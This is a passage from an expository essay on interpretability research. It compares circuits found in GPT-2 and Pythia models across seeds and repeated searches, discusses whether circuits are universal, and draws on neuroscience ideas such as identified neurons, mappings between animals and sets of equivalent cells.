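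The similar maps are weaker evidence that the circuits are the same. In the seed that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, a single direction accounted for about 95 percent of the variation between lists at the end of training. It reflected whether the heads as a whole supported or opposed a token. Two maps could therefore look alike even if individual heads did different things in the two models.

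### Different circuits from the same network

To study more than a few heads at a time, researchers represent a transformer as a graph. The nodes are its attention heads and blocks of hidden units, and an edge joins two nodes if the later one uses the earlier one's output. A circuit is a small set of edges that can still perform a task when an experimenter removes the other edges or replaces their signals with those from a different input. GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 edges, so researchers use automated searches to choose which ones belong in a circuit.

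*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a search can find two very different circuits for one task. The model had to complete sentences like "After Anna and Tom left, Tom sent a letter to" with the right name, "Anna". The search adjusted which edges to keep, favouring circuits that were accurate and small. Chen and colleagues then ran it again with a penalty for using edges from the first circuit.

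The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges. Dividing the number of shared edges by the number of different edges in the two circuits together gives their overlap:

$$\frac{96}{1158+1289-96}\approx 4.1\%.$$

Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Without the penalty, two searches that differed only in their random seed produced circuits with an overlap of 18.5 percent. If the circuits were equal in size, each shared about 31 percent of its edges with the other.

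The overlap in nodes was higher, at 64 percent in the penalised pair. This is not strong evidence of shared structure, because each circuit used around 70 percent of all the nodes, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54 percent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains several distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use, but their results give reason to doubt how separate these are. Removing either circuit from GPT-2 lowered its accuracy to about 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though over 90 percent of the other circuit's edges were still in place. An independent mechanism would be expected to keep working. Either the few shared edges are much more important than their number suggests, or the rest of the network interfered with the circuit that remained.

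The team also ran 20 searches with different seeds. The resulting circuits contained 6,560 different edges, but only 20 of those edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence against a common core. However, an edge with a 90 percent chance of appearing in each circuit has only a 12 percent chance of appearing in all 20, so most edges in even a fairly stable core would be missing from at least one circuit.

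Some very small sets of shared edges worked well by themselves. One set of 11 edges was over 90 percent accurate, and a set of three was 86.7 percent accurate. When the search could not use those three edges, it found no good circuit for the whole task, but it still found good circuits for each of the two orders in which the names can appear. This is the strongest evidence that GPT-2 can work without these edges. The results suggest a small core with some alternatives to it, more than a set of unrelated mechanisms.

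How much two circuits overlap also depends on what they have to reproduce. With another search method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 34 percent when they had to match all of GPT-2's next-token probabilities. The figure was 6.4 percent when they only had to favour the right name, because more circuits can pass this easier test.

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect many solutions. A network with $E$ edges contains $\binom{E}{s}$ possible circuits with $s$ edges. If there are more circuits than distinguishable patterns of output, at least two circuits must produce nearly the same output. This makes duplicate circuits plausible but does not guarantee them in a realistic test. GPT-2 has 32,500 edges, and the number of possible circuits with 1,000 edges has more than 1,900 digits. A test with 1,000 prompts and 100 distinguishable results per prompt has even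 more possible patterns of output, $100^{1000}=10^{2000}$. The argument also assumes that the effects of the edges are approximately additive.

### Many circuits, possibly one mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. They used a copying task suited to the induction circuit. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. The team drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, and from a mixture of all four.

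Their search method tests edges one at a time and keeps an edge only if replacing its signal noticeably changes the model's predictions. They ran it on each of five Pythia models with fixed weights, three times for each of the five sets of words, using new prompts each time. This produced 75 circuits. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits from the same model.

| Model | Same frequency band | Different bands |
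|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% |

In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of edges recurred in all three circuits from the same band. Yet each circuit was about as accurate on the others' test prompts as on its own. Across the five models, circuits were on average 0.990 to 1.017 times as accurate on another run's prompts as on their own.

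The different bands did not seem to need different computations either. Edges that appeared in circuits for only one band improved performance on the other bands almost as much as on that band. In the four larger models, edges that appeared for at least three of the five sets of words were enough to achieve nearly all of the full circuits' performance.

The edges common to all five sets mostly included the expected previous-token and induction heads. In Pythia-1.4B, the nodes they connected included all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern. But these edges alone achieved only about 14 percent of that model's full-circuit accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain this by redundancy. Several routes can carry the same signal, and the search needs to keep only some of them, so small differences between prompts can change which ones it keeps.

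A control experiment makes this explanation more convincing. The team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed in six of them that the rules relied on different components. The same tests then detected the difference, so the method can recognise at least some cases where a network uses two mechanisms.

The evidence is strong for copying, where researchers already knew what mechanism to expect. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to their subjects gave similar results. Neither experiment shows that GPT-2's circuits for choosing names share one mechanism, although the small sets of edges that Chen and colleagues found are consistent with a shared mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

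Studies can also disagree because they test circuits differently. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing edges of every component in it, including edges that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five sets by 85 percentage points, so two studies could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same edges are enough to perform the task.

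### Interpreting disagreement between seeds

Two circuits extracted from the same copy of Pythia-1.4B overlap by only 38.5 percent on average. If a researcher extracted one circuit from each of two training runs, matched their heads and found an overlap of 37 percent, that figure alone would not show that the runs had learned different circuits, because the researcher might have found much the same overlap without changing the seed. The overlap of 36.6 percent between frequency bands could also have been mistaken for evidence of different circuits if Bayat Makou and colleagues had not repeated the search within each band.

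Some apparent differences between *Tritonia* slugs likewise turned out to be changes within each slug. A trained network's weights stay fixed, however, so variation between repeated searches can come only from the search and its prompts.

As with SAEs, a useful comparison of two training runs would therefore include repeated searches within each run. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most searches, which would reduce the noise. Matching heads between runs would still add errors, because an edge has a counterpart only if the heads at both ends do. If the circuits still differed, the researcher would have to test whether the edges that differ also contribute different things.

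The studies of individual heads mostly avoid this problem because they measure every head directly, without a search. That makes their findings about timing and layers easier to trust, but the studies don't show how the rest of each network uses those heads.

All of these repeated comparisons used small models. The comparisons between seeds used a model with 3 million weights and Pythia models with 14 to 410 million. The repeated searches within one network used GPT-2 Small and Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues wrote that frontier models often had billions or trillions of weights. A model with one trillion would be about 2,400 times the size of Pythia-410M.

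Most developers do not release several training runs of the same model. Trott suggests starting with Pythia and another open family, OLMo 2. The results are also difficult to extrapolate to larger models. In Trott's experiment, timing differed less between the larger model sizes, while the circuits found in repeated searches generally overlapped less as models grew. This decline in overlap may depend more on the number of edges than on the number of weights. Pythia-1B has more weights than Pythia-410M but only about an eighth as many edges, and its circuits overlapped slightly more.

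## Explaining one system and explaining a whole class

Everyone who downloads the same trained network has the same units with the same weights. Interpretability researchers in different laboratories can therefore study the same unit, which neuroscientists can do only with identified neurons. But this only helps explain that one network. Applying the explanation to a second network requires a reason to think the two work alike and a standard for deciding whether they do.

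### The same network in every laboratory

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah listed six reasons why artificial networks are easier to understand than brains. For example, he can record every unit's response to as many inputs as he likes, and go back later to units that haven't changed. The sixth is that everyone can study exactly the same network. His example is unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, which he and his collaborators all know as a car detector. Thousands of such familiar units serve as "footholds" for exploring the rest of the network.

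OpenAI built a website called Microscope to make such units easy to look up. The site gives the example of a researcher who suggests that unit 4c:447 detects cars by combining a wheel detector, 4b:373, with a window detector, 4b:237. One person could check the wheel detector's connection to 4c:447 while another checked the window detector's, and they could then combine their results. People who share a copy of the weights can't mistake one unit for another, whereas experimenters who pool recordings can confuse cells.

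Researchers have to share the same copy of a network to refer to a unit by its number. OpenAI hoped that links to individual units would prevent confusion about which of five versions of InceptionV1 someone meant. A network retrained from a new seed may not have a car detector, and if it does, the detector will probably have a different number.

Olah contrasts this with neuroscience, where each brain has different neurons and nobody else can study the one that a colleague reports. He admits that he knows little about neuroscience, and the contrast is too strong. It holds for most vertebrate neurons, but a researcher who reads about C2 in *Tritonia* can find C2 in another slug. The two kinds of name have opposite strengths:

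| | C2 in *Tritonia* | Unit 4c:447 in InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| What a second laboratory studies | The corresponding cell in another slug | An exact copy of the same unit |
| Can its connections differ between laboratories? | Yes | No |
| Does the name work in a new individual? | Yes | Not after retraining |

Olah's advantage still holds, because if two laboratories disagree about a copied network, only their methods can differ. When two laboratories disagreed about the strength of *Tritonia*'s synapses, the cause could have been differences in the slugs, the saline or how long the brains had rested.

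### What copying can and can't replace

Copying removes the need for stereotypy when researchers assemble an explanation of one network, and it also lets them check the explanation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves:

- Images generated to excite the units as much as possible contain curves.
- The photographs that excite them most contain curves.
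- They respond to artificial curves at the expected angle, but not to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When a photograph is rotated, one unit stops responding as the next one starts.
- Their incoming weights form a recognisable method for detecting curves.
- Later units use them to detect things with curves in them, such as circles.
- Weights set by hand according to this explanation behave much like the originals.

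None of these tests needs a second network. Researchers needed many slugs to explain *Tritonia*'s swim because they couldn't run every test on one.

However, no number of tests on one network shows how common its circuits are. According to *Position*, most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single stage of training. Suppose that a share $p$ of all seeds would produce a certain circuit. The chance of finding it in all of $n$ randomly chosen training runs is $p^n$, so finding it in all of them rules out, at the usual 5 percent level, any share below

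$$0.05^{1/n}.$$

If every training run examined has a feature, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the share of all such runs that have it depends on how many were examined. The bound is 5 percent with one run and about 72 percent with nine, the number of Pythia seeds at each size. It takes 59 runs to reach 95 percent. Copies of one network count as a single run, even if a thousand laboratories study them.

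Researchers can also argue from a circuit's function that it is likely to recur. Trott suggests that a mechanism is more likely to recur if it works directly on the units of text that a model processes and clearly helps with the training task. Induction heads meet both conditions, since text often repeats itself and a model that copies earlier tokens predicts it better. This argument can make a small sample more convincing, but it doesn't rule out another mechanism that does the same job.

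How much this matters depends on the researcher's aim. Trott borrows two terms from psychology: idiographic research describes an individual case, and nomothetic research looks for general rules. Someone who wants to know why a particular model gave a particular answer has an idiographic aim and doesn't need other seeds. Bali and colleagues describe a case where other seeds are essential. Researchers who train a model on data about a disease shouldn't treat a circuit in it as a definitive account of the disease until they have found it in models trained from other seeds. Studying copies of one model could mislead them, because ten laboratories could all confirm the circuit without learning whether it reflects the disease or just how one training run fit the data.

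Differences between networks can also be useful evidence. *Position* describes a study that trained hundreds of small models and correlated their attention patterns with how they handled unfamiliar kinds of input, which would have been impossible if the models were identical. Differences between *Tritonia* slugs similarly revealed why cutting a nerve tract stops only some of them from swimming.

### If circuits don't recur

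Olah and colleagues thought that research on circuits could continue if universality proved false, but that it would have to change. They compared this to a world in which every species had cells with completely different internal parts, where biologists might study only a few important species. Interpretability researchers would likewise have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. If universality were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applied to every model. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over between models and others don't.

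Studying only a few models would be less limiting than studying only a few slugs, because a developer can run identical copies of one model for many users, and an explanation of that model applies to all of them. But parts of the explanation may become obsolete as soon as the developer trains a replacement.

Barez and colleagues warn that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others. They are right about the details but may be too pessimistic overall. Models share algorithms even under weak universality, so at least those should carry over. Someone who has explained one network that adds modulo 113 can look for waves in the next, even without knowing which frequencies it uses.

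Having to start the analysis again for each model is a more practical concern. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) expects that universal circuits would greatly reduce the work of analysis, but finds that many circuits are specific to a model or task.

If software could analyse each new model from scratch, generalising might be unnecessary. *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes this plausible for small models. It ran an automated search on models from six families, with 124 million to 2.8 billion weights, without tuning the method for each family. Each run took 86 to 366 seconds. But such a search only finds the parts that matter for a task, and someone still has to work out what those parts do. The February 2026 survey also reports that circuit analysis does not scale to models with hundreds of billions of weights.

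In reply to the objection, Trott argues that a theory of which models share mechanisms would itself be a sign of progress, and that researchers with thousands of separate analyses would need common terms to compare them. Both replies are reasonable, but neither would persuade someone who only wants to check one model.

A stronger reply is that analysing a single model also involves generalising, from the prompts a researcher has tested to those that users will enter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on 32 variants of four tasks, such as choosing the right name or doing arithmetic. The circuit found on each variant also worked on the other in only 43 of 136 pairs. By contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits worked equally well on rare and common words, perhaps because both need the same operation. So even with one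 fixed model and a fast search, researchers need to know which situations share a mechanism.

### Mapping a model to a brain as one maps brains to each other

Trott's five correspondences list ways in which two circuits can be alike, but don't specify how alike they must be. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) propose a way to set that standard when judging whether an artificial network explains a brain area. Since every animal's brain is different, the network has to explain a population of brains. Cao and Yamins argue that researchers should find out what kind of mapping they need to predict one animal's neurons from another's, then use the same kind to compare the model with an animal.

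For higher visual areas, researchers often use a linear mapping. The response of neuron $i$ in animal $T$ to a picture $x$ is then a weighted sum of the responses of neurons in animal $S$:

$$n_i^T(x)=\sum_j a_{ji}\,n_j^S(x).$$

Suppose $S$ has two neurons with responses $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $T$ has two with responses $t_1=2s_1+s_2$ and $t_2=s_1+2s_2$. No neuron in one animal matches a neuron in the other, but each animal's responses predict the other's exactly. For instance, $s_1=(2t_1-t_2)/3$.

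The right mapping depends on the brain area. Cao and Yamins think that neurons in the retina may largely match one to one, as identified neurons do. In the first visual area of the cortex, the mapping has to be looser than that but stricter than a linear mapping, because a mixture of edge detectors is not always an edge detector. Areas further from the eye probably need even looser mappings. Researchers therefore have to measure how alike two parts must be to count as the same.

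Cao and Yamins also require a model to perform the task itself, on new inputs of the kind the animal receives. This requirement and the mapping rule exclude some accurate models. For example, a seven-layer network can predict the output of a single cortical neuron very well, but its layers don't correspond to parts of the cell.

Cao and Yamins's standard also limits how well a model can be expected to do. They report a correlation of about 0.7 between the best networks' predictions and the responses of neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. Unpublished work suggested that one monkey's neurons predict another's with a correlation of about 0.8. Dividing 0.7 by 0.8 gives 0.88, so the models come fairly close to the limit. Cao and Yamins give a corrected figure of 0.93, which does not follow from this division.

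Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, put the proposal into practice by looking for the strictest kind of mapping that still predicts one individual from another as accurately as possible. They tested several kinds on image networks trained from different seeds, on recordings from 31 mice and on human brain scans.

Matching individual units, a strict method, gave the worst predictions in all three groups. It was also poor at telling brain areas apart, because it made the same area look different in different individuals. Linear mapping worked best on the human scans. For the networks and mice, a modified version did better. It approximately reverses the nonlinear function that each unit applies, maps the results linearly, then applies the function again. In the networks, activity was almost linearly related across seeds before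 the function was applied and less so afterwards.

Strict matching is not always worse. Thobani and colleagues studied mammals' visual areas and networks trained on images, but in *Tritonia*'s swim circuit, matching C2 to C2 is both strict and accurate.

They also recommend mapping in both directions between model and brain. A model that contained every signal in a brain area, along with many that no brain has, would predict the brain well but be predicted poorly by it.

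*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) turns a similar idea into a test that a model passes if its internal representations are as close to a brain's as brains' are to each other. This standard can be too low. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. With a linear mapping, the best models predicted activity in most brain areas at least as well as other people's brains did. But highly ranked models often failed to reproduce how each area relates to the others, a pattern that was very stable from person to person. The models may have scored so well partly because another person's scan contains measurement noise and a model's activations don't.

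### When individuals use different mechanisms

Cao and Yamins's standard works best when all the individuals share a mechanism. If they don't, as with the rats that used different mixtures of three mechanisms, an average score can hide how they differ.

Suppose that five of ten rats use mechanism A and five use mechanism B. Rats with the same mechanism predict each other's activity with a score of 0.9, and rats with different mechanisms with a score of 0.5. Each rat has four others like it and five unlike it, so the average score between rats is

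$$\frac{4\times0.9+5\times0.5}{9}\approx0.68.$$

A model that predicts as well as a rat with mechanism A scores 0.9 on half of the rats and 0.5 on the others, so it averages 0.70. A model that resembles neither mechanism but scores 0.70 on every rat has the same average. Both models pass, although only the first describes a mechanism that any rat uses.

Reporting a score for each rat would separate these two models only if the score is sensitive to the mechanism. Results from real rats suggest that it may not be. Pagan and colleagues found that a standard analysis of neural activity gave much the same results in rats as in monkeys that had done a similar task with visual signals. They also showed that existing recordings were compatible with every mixture of the three mechanisms. They could tell the rats apart only after using their theory to predict which measurements would differ. Mapping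 between individuals is therefore a good way to test whether a model fits a population, but a poor way to discover how many mechanisms the population contains.

Artificial networks trained from different seeds may not help to fill this gap. When Pagan and colleagues trained recurrent networks in the usual way, the networks covered only a small part of the range of possible solutions, so the team had to construct others deliberately. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* suggests a higher standard for models that claim to explain variability: they should differ from one another as real animals do. Networks trained in the usual way would probably not meet this standard on the rats' task. Thobani and colleagues likewise acknowledge that differences between seeds may not resemble those between brains.

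### Addressable neurons and sets of equivalent cells

Researchers who can't match single cells between animals can still compare units smaller than whole brain areas, and Bullock proposed two such options. One was "addressable neurons", a term he introduced in 1978 for both unique cells and cells in a group that lie close together and share functions to some degree. A researcher can find such a group again in another animal, but not necessarily the same cell within it. The term never became widely used.

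Bullock's other option was a set of equivalent cells, which might contain two, ten or a hundred neurons that are fully equivalent to each other and distinguishable from all others. By his strict standard, two touch neurons with the same shape and chemistry belong to different sets if they respond to different parts of a finger. He guessed that sets of more than a few thousand cells are rare, and that neurons more often overlap only partly in what they do. He thought that octopuses, squid and many vertebrates rely more on large or overlapping sets than snails, insects and leeches do, perhaps because this helps them detect faint signals and make finer distinctions.

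Sets make a circuit much easier to map. Nine unique neurons form 36 pairs, but if they belong to three sets of three, there are only six kinds of pair to test, three between sets and three within them. Each kind can be tested using any members of the relevant sets.

The drawback is that pooling can hide how the individual cells connect. Suppose that an experimenter tests one cell from set A and one from set B in each of many animals, and finds a connection in a third of them. Perhaps every A cell connects to exactly one of the three B cells. Or perhaps each pair has an independent one-in-three chance of connecting, in which case an A cell has no partner in set B with probability

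$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^3\approx0.30.$$

The two circuits could behave very differently yet produce the same pooled results. To distinguish them, the experimenter would have to test one A cell with all three B cells in the same animal.

Image networks have similar groups. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each unit has many copies with identical weights, each applied to a different part of the image. Olah estimates that this sharing often reduces the number of distinct units in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more, leaving about 1,000 in InceptionV1. The copies aren't equivalent by Bullock's strict rule, because they respond to different places. But researchers know exactly how the copies differ, so they can study one and apply the result to the rest.

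Curve detectors form a looser group because their weights differ. Olah and colleagues call this group a family. A researcher studying a new image network can look for the whole family and then tell its members apart by the angles of their curves, even though their unit numbers have changed.

A researcher must choose the criteria for Bullock's sets in advance. Thobani and colleagues hope to find such groups automatically by searching large datasets for the strictest mapping that still predicts accurately. They expect this search to pick out small groups of neurons that match across animals, some of which may be cell types.
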